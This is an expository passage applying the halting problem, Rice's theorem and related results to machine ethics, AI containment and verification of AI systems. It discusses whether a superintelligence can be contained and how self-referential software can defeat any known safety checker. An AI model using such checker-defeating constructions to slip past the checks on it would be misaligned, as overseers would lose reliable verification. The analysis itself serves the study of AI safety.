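While the robot looks for a harmful input, it can also look for a proof that there is none. It would do this in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. If the system proves only truths, both searches give only correct answers, and together they would settle many cases, but not all. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012), a survey of examples from all over mathematics, explains that any such system leaves infinitely many cases of an undecidable problem unsettled. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the right answers by hand and would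 then have an algorithm for the whole problem.

Every engineer whose case stays unsettled forever is innocent, because the search for a harmful input would have caught her if she were guilty. A robot that holds each suspect until it has cleared her will never release a guilty one, but it will hold some innocent ones for life. The robot could instead have a deadline and a default action, which is what it does if it has no answer by then. If the default is release, it never holds an innocent engineer past the deadline, but it releases every guilty one whose harmful input it has not yet found. With a longer deadline it catches more of them, but no deadline is long enough to catch them all, because an engineer can always write software that needs a longer sequence of signals before it does harm.

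The moral rule in the example covers guilty and innocent suspects, but gives no guidance about those whose guilt the robot hasn't been able to determine. The robot's builder has to decide how many workers' lives are worth risking to avoid detaining an innocent person, and for how long. This is a hard but ordinary moral question, and the halting problem has no bearing on the answer. The builder could also avoid much of the difficulty by asking the engineer for a proof that her software is safe, as Englert and colleagues recommend for intelligent machines generally. The robot can check a finished proof in a finite time.

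### Rare cases and hostile ones

Englert and colleagues prove that every robot of this kind fails on some suspect or other. No single situation is undecidable, but they sometimes describe their result as if it were about a single suspect. Their abstract describes one situation in which a robot "provably cannot decide algorithmically" which of two choices is better. A press report, Motherboard's *Does the Halting Problem Mean No Moral Robots*, opened with the claim that computability theory will prevent AI programs from correctly determining whether to kill. It ended with the more accurate statement that one can still prove particular programs correct.

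Englert and colleagues concede that the cases in which the robot fails may be rare and artificial, because the theorem concerns the worst case. They add that a typical program is surprisingly hard to define, as is "most" when there are infinitely many programs. One can calculate the share of programs up to a certain length that cause failure and let the length grow, but the result depends heavily on how one writes programs down. Even the choice between UTF-8 and UTF-16, two standard ways of storing text, makes an exponential difference.

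*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* considers Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand edge. It describes a set of programs for which a fast algorithm decides halting, and this set's share of all programs with n states approaches 100% as n grows. This happens because the head of a randomly chosen machine almost always falls off the edge of the tape. Railway software is not written by choosing rules at random, so the result is of little help to the robot.

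Tests on programs that people have written are more relevant. The developers of CWM, a language model for computer code, tested whether models could tell if a program stops. They expected the test to be difficult because the problem is undecidable, but *CWM* (2025) reports that their model and a rival both got about 94% of the answers right at the first attempt.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a yearly competition for verification software. Each model had to determine whether a program stops on all possible inputs, which resembles the robot's question about the switch. The competition deducts 32 points for wrongly reporting that a program always stops, 16 for wrongly reporting that it can run forever, and none for answering "unknown". Sultan and colleagues therefore took ten answers from a model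 for each program and reported "unknown" if the answers conflicted. With this method, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, would have come second and third against the competition's specialised tools.

The models were much worse at giving evidence for their answers. When they correctly reported that a program could run forever, they also had to describe an endless run in a form that a checking tool could confirm, and they managed this only about 41% of the time. That would be a serious weakness in a guard who has to justify keeping someone in custody. The guard also can't answer "unknown" without penalty, as the models could, because the suspect stays in the cell until it decides. The competition includes only programs for which the organisers have a recorded answer, so the sample leaves out programs that nobody can settle.

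A low failure rate on ordinary software is also less reassuring when the suspect can choose the program. Suppose the villainess has a copy of the robot's checking program, R. She can write switch software that contains its own text and that of R. When it receives n signals, it runs the first n steps of R's examination of this same software. It sends a train at the workers if R has classified it as harmless by then, and otherwise switches correctly. So if R classifies the software as harmless, a long enough sequence of signals will cause a disaster. If R classifies it as dangerous, or never gives an answer, the software is harmless and the robot is holding somebody it ought to release. The robot gets her case wrong whatever R does, even though the software runs in linear time. Keeping R secret would make this attack harder, but some software would still defeat R.

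Few people would call this engineer innocent, even when R condemns her software and so makes it harmless, because she wrote it to kill the workers if the robot trusted her. The rule in the example still requires the robot to release her, because it depends only on what the code can do, not on what she intended. Englert and colleagues needed a rule that nobody could dispute, but this one is open to dispute in the very cases that defeat the robot.

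### Whether the robot has done wrong

The example doesn't show that right and wrong are uncomputable, because the robot knows the moral rule and fails only to work out a fact. Whether the robot has failed morally depends on a long-running dispute about what "right" means. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes Derek Parfit's definitions of several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and whose beliefs were true.

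*Objectivism and Perspectivism About the Epistemic Ought* (McHugh and Way, 2017) borrows an example from another philosopher in which the two senses conflict. Everything a doctor knows suggests that drug A would save her patient and drug B would kill him, but in fact drug A is the lethal one. Prescribing A is wrong in the fact-relative sense and right in the evidence-relative sense. The same is true of shooting the villainess at the rusted switch.

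Englert and colleagues say the robot behaves morally if it holds the engineer when her software is actually harmful and releases her when it is not. By this standard, their earlier cases already showed that no agent, human or machine, always acts rightly, because nobody can see every patch of rust. The last case shows that a machine can fail even with all the information and unlimited time.

Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, rejects the standard itself and holds that the right act is the one that is best given the agent's unavoidable uncertainty. Much of the debate concerns a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. She knows that one of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. It seems clear that she should prescribe A, although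 she knows that it isn't the best drug. Some philosophers disagree, including Fred Feldman, who discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best. Mason accepts that the example alone won't convince Feldman.

In the railway case, the equivalent of drug A would be to let the engineer go home without installing her software. This may waste a good control unit, but it doesn't risk the workers' lives or keep an innocent person in a cell. The robot lacks this option only because the example leaves it out.

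Evidence-relative duty is harder to apply to the robot than to Jill, because the robot doesn't lack evidence. The source code determines whether the software is harmful, so one could argue that a fully rational agent who had read it would know the answer, and that the robot should act on that answer. Ordinary probability theory supports this view. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The theory requires us to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever it follows from, so we would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

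Mason thinks that full rationality is too much to require of real agents. She thinks rightness should depend instead on what a reasonable agent would believe, someone who is rational enough and good enough at estimating probabilities. In the robot's case, full rationality would require something that no algorithm could achieve.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe one way to be sensibly uncertain about logical facts. They treat probabilities as prices for bets that pay a dollar if a statement is true, and require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. They prove that some algorithm meets this requirement. If every program in an efficiently generated sequence stops, the probability the algorithm assigns to the nth program stopping approaches 1 as n increases. If none of the programs stops, then for any time limit that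 can be computed from n, the probability it assigns to the nth program stopping within that limit approaches 0. After seeing enough harmless software of a similar pattern, a robot that reasoned this way could become confident that the next example would do no harm for a very long time. But Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the algorithm is inefficient and may converge slowly, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't cover the one suspect now in the cell.

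The robot might also be excused by the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses this principle against the view that we ought always to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She argues that she can't beat Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion, even though at least one series of moves that she is able to make would beat him. In her view, we are unable to produce the best consequences in the same way, so we can't have a duty to produce them.

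The robot, too, can open the door or keep it shut, and one of these is right. An objectivist can therefore reply that the robot has a duty to do the right one, which it is able to do whether or not it knows which one that is. Andrić argues that the considerations behind "ought implies can" count against objective duties even when the act itself is possible. This seems a fair point about blame, at least, since it is hard to blame someone for not doing something they had no way of knowing was right.

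If "ought" implies "can", a machine can't have a duty to hold every guilty engineer and release every innocent one, because no algorithm can do that. But it can still have a duty to check as well as is reasonably possible, so the principle may not excuse a particular mistake. Suppose the villainess's software sends a train at the workers whenever it receives three identical signals in a row. If the robot lets her install it, the halting problem is no excuse, because a few seconds of testing would have exposed her.

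## The drone that might never finish deliberating

Englert and colleagues' robot fails to work out a fact about someone else's program. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to a machine's own moral reasoning. He concludes that machines that learn their moral principles from data, rather than receiving them from a programmer, can't reason morally as people do and so can't be moral agents.

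His conclusion concerns "explicit" ethical machines, one of four types that Moor distinguished in 2006. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes all four. Some machines merely have ethical effects, such as robot jockeys, and some are safe by design, such as a good autopilot. Explicit ethical agents work with ethical considerations directly, for example by estimating utilities. Full ethical agents can also justify their judgements.

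### Passamonti's argument

Passamonti first puts moral problems into a form that a computer can handle, the "algorithmic moral question" of whether action x has moral property P, for example whether a certain air strike is permissible. The answer must be consistent with the machine's earlier moral commitments, so the machine can't condemn one strike and later approve an identical one.

He then imagines a military drone on its way to attack a target. Civilians gather near the target as human shields. The strike may no longer be permissible, so the drone has to deliberate again, but its earlier decision stands until it reaches a new one. If the new deliberation never ends, the drone continues its mission and strikes.

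A second machine, the Moral Checking Machine, is meant to determine whether the drone will reach a new decision. Passamonti uses the halting problem to argue that it can't. He requires a moral agent to be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances, as he thinks a human operator always would. Nothing guarantees that the drone will reach one, so he denies that it is a moral agent.

### From the checker to the drone

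A moral question of the form "does x have P?" can still be decidable. If P means "will hit a point within 200 metres of a person the sensors have detected", a program can answer the question with a little arithmetic.

Consistency can be harder to check. If the commitments are built from n simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", a program can try all 2<sup>n</sup> ways of making the statements true or false. But if they are general rules about all people and all strikes, written in the standard logic of "all" and "some", the work of Church and Turing implies that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent. This result would be a better starting point for an undecidability argument than the drone's hesitation. However, it would apply most directly to machines with written rules, and Passamonti's argument is about machines that have learned from data.

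His argument about the Moral Checking Machine misstates the halting problem by treating it as proof that no checker could tell whether a given machine will stop on a given input. Turing's theorem rules out only a single checker that works for all machines and all inputs. This drone will either reach a decision about these civilians or it won't, and a suitable checker may well be able to establish which. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. No program can determine whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave as its makers intend, but engineers can build systems from parts whose properties they have already proved.

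Engineers can also prove that particular programs stop. The traditional method is to find a whole number that gets smaller each time the program goes round a loop but can never fall below zero. In a large program, it may be very hard to find one number that works throughout. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) describes a method that scales to large programs because engineers can build the proof in pieces. They may use several such numbers, as long as, for any two points in the run, at least one of the numbers is smaller at the later point. If the program ran forever, Ramsey's theorem, a result in logic, would guarantee an endless series of points at which the same number kept getting smaller. That is impossible for a whole number that can't fall below zero, so the program must stop.

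The drone's deliberation might end in every situation it could meet, even if nobody could prove this in advance. Passamonti's argument depends on the drone failing to decide in some case, and the halting problem doesn't show that it ever will.

### Learned machines usually stop

It is often easiest to prove that a machine will stop when it is one that learns from data. An ordinary feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. Melo and colleagues point out that such a network always halts because it does a fixed amount of computation. If it needs ten billion operations and runs on a processor that performs a trillion a second, it will classify a picture in a hundredth of a second, whether or not the picture shows civilians. A program that applies hand-written rules by searching for a proof is more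 likely to run forever.

A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers limit the number of pieces. Some methods make a model reason for longer by suppressing the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". An AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, adds another loop that needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that covers the whole system and forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

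They also suggest including a time penalty in the system's goals. Its utility would be U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. A system that maximised U would eventually gain nothing by continuing. But a fault in its reasoning could keep it running, whereas an external counter would still stop it. Melo and colleagues accept that a guarantee of stopping doesn't make a system behave well. For example, a drone that always answers within a hundredth of a second may still give the wrong answer.

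### What happens at the deadline

A programmer can make any deliberation stop by adding a timer that triggers a default action, like the deadline for the railway robot. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) considers deciders with a time limit and counts silence as a "no". His example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain point. These decisions are computable, because one can run the decider until the time limit and see what it does. Every drone with a timer therefore has a Moral Checking Machine, which runs a copy of the drone's program until the deadline.

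Passamonti's drone kills the civilians because its default is to continue. If its designers changed the default to "abort", the drone would break off the attack unless it had confirmed by the deadline that the strike was still permissible. It would then spare the civilians even if it never finished deliberating, though neither its deliberation nor Turing's theorem would have changed.

The new default has its own drawbacks. If the civilians were never in danger, perhaps because they had left by the time of the strike, the drone lets a legitimate target escape. An enemy who learns how the drone works can protect himself by keeping it undecided, which may encourage him to use human shields. Aborting may also be impossible once the drone has released its missile. The new default also doesn't stop a drone that finishes deliberating in time and wrongly concludes that it should strike.

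A designer could compare the two defaults by their expected harm. Let p be the probability that the strike would be wrong, given that the drone has not finished deliberating by the deadline. Let H be the harm of a wrongful strike and M the harm of letting a legitimate target escape. The expected harm is pH if the default is to continue and (1 − p)M if it is to abort, so continuing is better only when p is less than M/(M + H). If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, p must be below 10%. But p will often be higher than in an average mission, because the arrival of civilians tends to make a case hard to settle. Actual targeting rules may require the drone to abort even when this calculation favours continuing.

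Passamonti could reply that a default is not a decision, since the designers chose it long before the civilians arrived. But the designers could make the drone reach a new decision in all circumstances by having it toss a coin at the deadline, and nobody would call it a moral agent for that. If the coin toss doesn't count as a decision because the drone had no good reason for it, then what matters is how the drone reaches its decisions, and the halting problem is irrelevant to that.

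### Algorithms that can be interrupted

A drone with a timer wastes its deliberation if the deadline comes just before it finishes. Dean and Boddy (1988) addressed this problem in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* with what they named anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Suspending and resuming it also takes little overhead.

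Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but when several objects are on the belt, it has to divide its time between them. If each extra moment of analysis brings a smaller gain than the last, the best schedule can be found by working backwards from the final deadline and giving each slice of time to the pending object whose classification would improve most.

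Modern object detectors can work in a similar way. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) describes a neural network that can give a valid prediction whenever the system interrupts it. The paper contrasts this with a trivial anytime model, which returns a default prediction until it has finished. Passamonti's drone is like the trivial model, with "continue" as its default.

How long the drone should deliberate depends on what is lost by waiting. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, Horvitz (2013) proposes weighing the expected benefit of further computation against the harm of acting later. A physician, for example, may prefer a rough recommendation now to an exact one after the patient has deteriorated. Horvitz criticises computer scientists for studying mainly how long algorithms take to finish, when the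 quality of the answer they can find in the time available is often more important. This criticism also applies to Passamonti's test, which depends only on whether the deliberation ends.

A real drone would probably need several such algorithms, for example to detect people, predict their movements and choose an action. Time spent detecting people more accurately leaves less for predicting where they will go. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problem of controlling systems that combine several algorithms in this way.

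Moral decisions don't always improve gradually. An estimate of the number of people near a target can become steadily more accurate, but the choice between striking and aborting has no intermediate values. The current answer could switch from "abort" to "strike" and back again during the analysis, and a strike can't be undone. A cautious designer would therefore make "abort" the initial answer and allow it to change only when the estimated risk to civilians fell below a fixed limit. An anytime algorithm still has a default action, its answer at the start, but the default matters less as the analysis improves.

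In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, cope with interruptions. They tested mostly small models whose weights anyone can download, on mathematics and programming problems. When they cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, and accuracy generally rose the more reasoning they had completed. But on hard problems the models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long as usual. A deadline that ends only the reasoning stage may therefore not produce an answer on time.

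The models handled new information less well. In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and a correction partway through the reasoning changes the lowest score to 1. One model repeatedly returned to the original wording and treated the correction as possibly wrong. Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60%. With a short added statement that the user had verified the correction, the problem disappeared on the easier mathematics tests but not on the harder ones or in programming.

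This is closer than the halting problem to what goes wrong in Passamonti's story. Civilians appear partway through the mission, and the machine continues with a plan that doesn't account for them. Such a machine can decide on time and still kill them. Better training or design might fix the fault, since no theorem rules this out.

### Unpredictability and moral agency

A machine can be hard to predict even with a timer. Lloyd shows that no general method can always predict a time-limited decider's choice within the time the decider itself is allowed. Otherwise, as in Turing's proof, a decider could run the method on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted. So a general method must sometimes take more steps than the decider, although a checker with a faster processor might still finish first.

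Lloyd thinks this unpredictability explains why people feel free, and he doesn't count it against the decider. Even if our decisions are fully determined, we can't in general know what they will be without going through the work of making them. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate human decision-making. On that assumption, his results apply to people as well as machines, so if unpredictability disqualified the drone from moral agency, it would disqualify us too.

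The usual criteria for moral agency don't include predictability. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most philosophers deny moral responsibility to AI agents because these agents have no real goals of their own and so can't be expected to justify their actions. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) contrasts two views. One is that moral responsibility requires consciousness and emotions such as remorse. The other, Daniel Dennett's, is that it is enough to respond to reasons and act on one's values. A machine could fail all these tests even if it halted on every input and anyone could predict its answers. So Passamonti may be right that his drone is not a moral agent, but the halting problem gives no reason to think so.

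Being predictable doesn't disqualify anyone from being a moral agent either. Lloyd recalls that for years he studied the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt he was choosing freely, though his wife knew what he would order. We can predict just as easily that an honest cashier will return a wallet a customer leaves on the counter, and we don't think less of her as a moral agent for it.

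## Checking whether a program will do harm

People will want to know in advance that a machine won't hurt them, whether or not it counts as a moral agent. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can have this assurance about a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. In its scenario, experts test the machine in perfect isolation and then have to decide whether to let it out.

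### A program that waits and then does harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. A function Harm(R, D) determines whether running a program R on input D will harm humans. A function Control(R, D) then blocks the run if it would do harm and allows it otherwise. To show that Harm can't exist, they use the same kind of reduction as the one about erasing a file. A program they call HaltHarm takes any Turing machine T and any input I, and runs T on I. This harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. If T stops, HaltHarm carries out HarmHumans, a command that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a Harm function that was right about every program and every input would decide the halting problem.

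The proof is correct, and a better definition of harm would not change the result. The proof requires only a command that causes harm and a way to run T without causing harm.

HaltHarm is one fixed program and only its input varies, so the theorem applies even to a single machine if the task is to sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. But an inspector could easily decide whether to release HaltHarm, because its last line is a command to harm people, and anyone could trigger it with a T that stops at once.

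Alfonseca and colleagues also write that a solution to the harming problem would have to simulate the program. This claim is too strong, because a checker can often determine what a program will do without running it. For example, it can determine that a program without loops or jumps will stop.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine. An ordinary laptop can do this too, within the limits of its memory, and we can still be sure that it won't harm anyone tonight if it will only run an alarm clock. The paper's corollary is that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, which is a much weaker claim than the one in its title.

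A guard could prevent harm without predicting it, by letting HaltHarm run and blocking HarmHumans if the program ever reached it. This would prevent harm on every input without interrupting any harmless run. Real harm seldom comes from a single labelled command, though. A machine might order a dozen chemicals that are dangerous only in combination, and the guard might not detect the danger until the last delivery. The guard would then need to recognise harm in time, which has little to do with the halting problem.

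### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice published a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for all programs which ones have it. What a program computes is the output it gives for each input, or no output if it runs forever on that input. Two programs with very different code can compute the same thing.

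The proof is another reduction from the halting problem:

1. Choose any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that E lacks the property. If E has it, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.
2. Choose a program G that has the property.
3. Given any program P and input y, write a new program N. Whatever input x it receives, N first runs P on y and discards the result. If that run ends, N runs G on x and gives G's output.
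4. If P stops on y, N computes exactly what G computes, so N has the property.
5. If P never stops on y, N never gets past its opening stage. It then computes what E computes, which is nothing, so N lacks the property.
6. N has the property exactly when P stops on y. An algorithm that decided the property for all programs would therefore decide the halting problem.

Suppose the property is that a program never advises a patient to stop taking insulin. E has this property because it gives no advice, so the proof uses the opposite property, that a program sometimes gives this advice. G is then some program that gives it, and N gives it exactly when P stops. This is HaltHarm again, with bad advice as the harm.

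Alfonseca and colleagues word Rice's theorem too loosely when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can count the states in a machine's description to decide whether there are at most 100. It can also decide whether a program's text contains a certain command, or whether the program stops on a given input within 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover such properties, because two programs can compute the same thing and differ in length, wording or speed.

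Melo and colleagues make a similar but smaller mistake. They say Rice's theorem covers the question of whether an AI ever reaches a certain internal state. It doesn't, because two systems can give the same outputs through different internal states. The question is also undecidable for arbitrary programs, but showing this requires a separate proof.

The correction matters in practice because a checker can use a program's text. A hospital might accept advisory software only if its text contains no command that changes a drug pump's setting. This check takes a moment, and no program that passes it will ever change a setting, provided the program can't rewrite itself or call other programs.

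Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, suggests that instructors who have just proved Rice's theorem ask their students which products come with guarantees that the theorem rules out. His examples are automated content moderation, automated code review and the verification of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems, and he concludes that their guarantees can never be total. This is a good test for a tool that is claimed to judge any program. It is less fair to a developer who promises that one particular system never deletes a file, since she may have a proof. Content moderation is an odd example, because moderators mostly judge posts, which are not programs.

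### Sound checkers and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it never approves a bad program, and complete if it approves every good one. If the property being checked concerns what programs compute, Rice's theorem implies that no checker can be sound and complete and always give an answer. Either one is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. The practical aim is a sound checker that approves as many good programs as possible.

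Even with unlimited time, a sound checker, meaning one that never approves a harmful program, can't approve every harmless one. Suppose harm consists in carrying out a recognisable command. A search for that command would eventually detect any harmful program. If the checker eventually approved every harmless program, running it alongside the search would always determine whether a program is harmful, which no algorithm can do.

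For any sound checker C, we can write a harmless program that C won't approve, using the same trick the villainess used against the railway's robot. Let Q be a program that runs C on Q's own text and does harm exactly when C approves. If C approved Q, Q would do harm, and C wouldn't be sound. So C can't approve Q, and Q never does any harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, we will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that must always answer "harmful" or "harmless". But such a checker can still be sound, meaning that it never approves a harmful program. The theorem implies only that a sound checker will wrongly reject some harmless programs.

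How many harmless programs a sound checker refuses depends largely on who writes them. It would probably refuse most software written without any thought of proof, but programmers who know the checker can adapt their programs to it. The standard Java compiler, for example, refuses a program unless it can establish that every local variable has a value before the program uses it. It will refuse a correct program that sets a variable only if it is raining and later prints the variable only if it is raining, so the programmer has to rewrite the code.

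Proof-carrying code, which Gumbau Mezquita discusses as a way to contain AI, also requires the program's author to supply the proof of safety. The machine must attach a proof that its next action is safe, and a simple checker verifies the proof quickly. The machine therefore can't take a safe action if it finds no proof, or finds only one that is too long for the checker.

Rejecting every program that hasn't been proven safe is itself safe only if people can safely do without those programs. If a checker rejects a ventilator's control software, for example, the patient still needs help breathing. Rejection can also cause harm, so somebody has to compare that harm with the risk of running unproven software.

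### Busy beavers

To show how hard checking can be, Alfonseca and colleagues use a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The game involves all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape of zeros. Among those that stop, the busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most 1s on the tape. A related number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before stopping. If an algorithm could compute S(n) for every n, we could tell whether an n-state machine stops on this tape by running it for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. This version of the halting problem is undecidable too, so no algorithm computes S(n) for every n.

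As Alfonseca and colleagues noted in 2021, mathematicians then knew the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but for about 40 others, no one had managed to prove that they run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligent machine, which would have vastly more states, must be harder to check than these.

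Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proving that S(5) is 47,176,870. No five-state machine that eventually stops runs longer than Marxen and Buntrock's. Allen Brady, who had published the proof for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). The work began in 2022 on an open website, and most of the contributors had no academic post. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

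There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration cut the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out variants that didn't need separate treatment. It then ran a series of programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of machine, and passed any machine that one decider couldn't settle to the next. Most deciders try to show that a machine runs forever by looking for a set of configurations that includes every configuration the machine visits, contains no stopping configuration, and is closed, meaning that the machine's rules never lead out of it. The deciders couldn't settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines goes through more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> apparently chaotic steps before it settles into an endless loop, and the proof for another runs to almost 7,000 lines.

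The collaboration answered every question in a large finite class without a universal method, which is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem. It is unlikely to get much further this way. The best six-state machine yet found stops after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos, and other six-state machines seem to pose hard mathematical problems. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine can be built that stops if and only if the conjecture is false, so nobody could determine S(25) without settling it.

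These difficulties arise from trying to decide whether every machine of a given size halts. The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a single machine is to check. A machine with a thousand states is easy to check if it just writes a thousand ones and stops. Developers need to check only the program they intend to run, and they can choose an easy one. However, nobody designed the thirteen difficult machines to be obscure. The search found them because it covered every machine of that size, and they show how strangely even a tiny program can behave. Machine learning also produces programs that nobody wrote by hand, so developers who use it can't count on getting one that is easy to check.

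### Building only what can pass

Melo and colleagues propose that engineers build systems only from a finite set of parts proven to have the desired property, using a finite set of operations proven to preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many different systems this way, all with the property. In effect, this is a sound but incomplete checker, because it rejects every system built any other way, including good ones.

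Stopping suits this method well, because if two programs always stop, a program that runs one after the other always stops too. Harmlessness doesn't combine so easily. One program might read a patient's record to her doctor, and another might publish whatever text it receives. Each is acceptable alone, but connecting them could make the patient's record public. Engineers must therefore prove that the combination is safe, as well as each part.

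Melo and colleagues assume that a judge already exists, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. J checks the system's output, and if J returns "false", the system instead gives a fixed output that J is known to accept. Every final output then passes J, however bad the original system is, as long as that system always stops. Their example is an image classifier that should report the probability that a picture shows a cat. It might report 1.3 for an unusual picture, so a final step changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0. The result is then a valid probability, though it may still be the wrong one. Melo and colleagues accept that such replacements may make a system less accurate, and that writing J is the main difficulty.

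An AI agent acts many times in a loop, so J, like the guard who watched the chemical orders, may approve each output and still miss the harm that a series of them does together.

Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system always stops, its other properties become decidable. This is true if every input is L bits long, because one can run the system on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and have J examine each output, though even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10<sup>236</sup> possible versions. The claim is false if inputs can be any length. The railway engineer's switch software always stopped quickly, but no algorithm could decide in every case whether some input would make it misdirect a train.

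### Finite machines and machines that change

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns finite structures, each of which consists of finitely many objects and some relations among them, such as a group of people and the facts about who outranks whom. It also concerns first-order sentences, which describe structures using relations, "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". For one finite structure and one sentence, an algorithm can go through the objects and check whether the sentence is true. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm decides, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof runs as follows:

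1. Take any Turing machine M with its input. Write a first-order sentence that describes a grid, with moments of time along one side and squares of the tape along the other. The sentence states how the tape looks at the start, that each moment follows from the previous one by M's rules, and that M has stopped at some moment.
2. If M stops, a finite grid has room for the whole run, so the sentence is true in some finite structure.
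3. If M never stops, no finite grid contains a finished run. The sentence is then false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them.
4. An algorithm that could tell whether the negation is true in all finite structures would therefore decide the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that an exhaustive search can certify a safety property for one fixed finite system, but that no algorithm can do so for all possible finite hardware. He adds that searching even one system may take impossibly long, which is a matter for complexity theory.

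Both inferences are correct, but they do little to refute the proposal. Melo and colleagues want to build particular systems that come with proofs, which doesn't require an algorithm for all hardware. Also, a machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations, even if it rewrites its own program within that memory. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only where the structures can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to such a machine.

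Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. We can still prove that particular sentences do. Suppose that nobody in a group outranks themselves, and that whoever outranks your superior also outranks you. Then in every finite group of this kind, somebody has no superior. If you start with anyone and keep moving up to a superior, you can never meet the same person twice, so in a finite group you must reach the top. This argument covers infinitely many structures.

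Gumbau Mezquita is mainly concerned with systems that keep changing. He represents the change by a computable rule that takes the text of the current version and returns the text of the next. For certain rules and safety properties, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the current one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, and that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be permanently certified.

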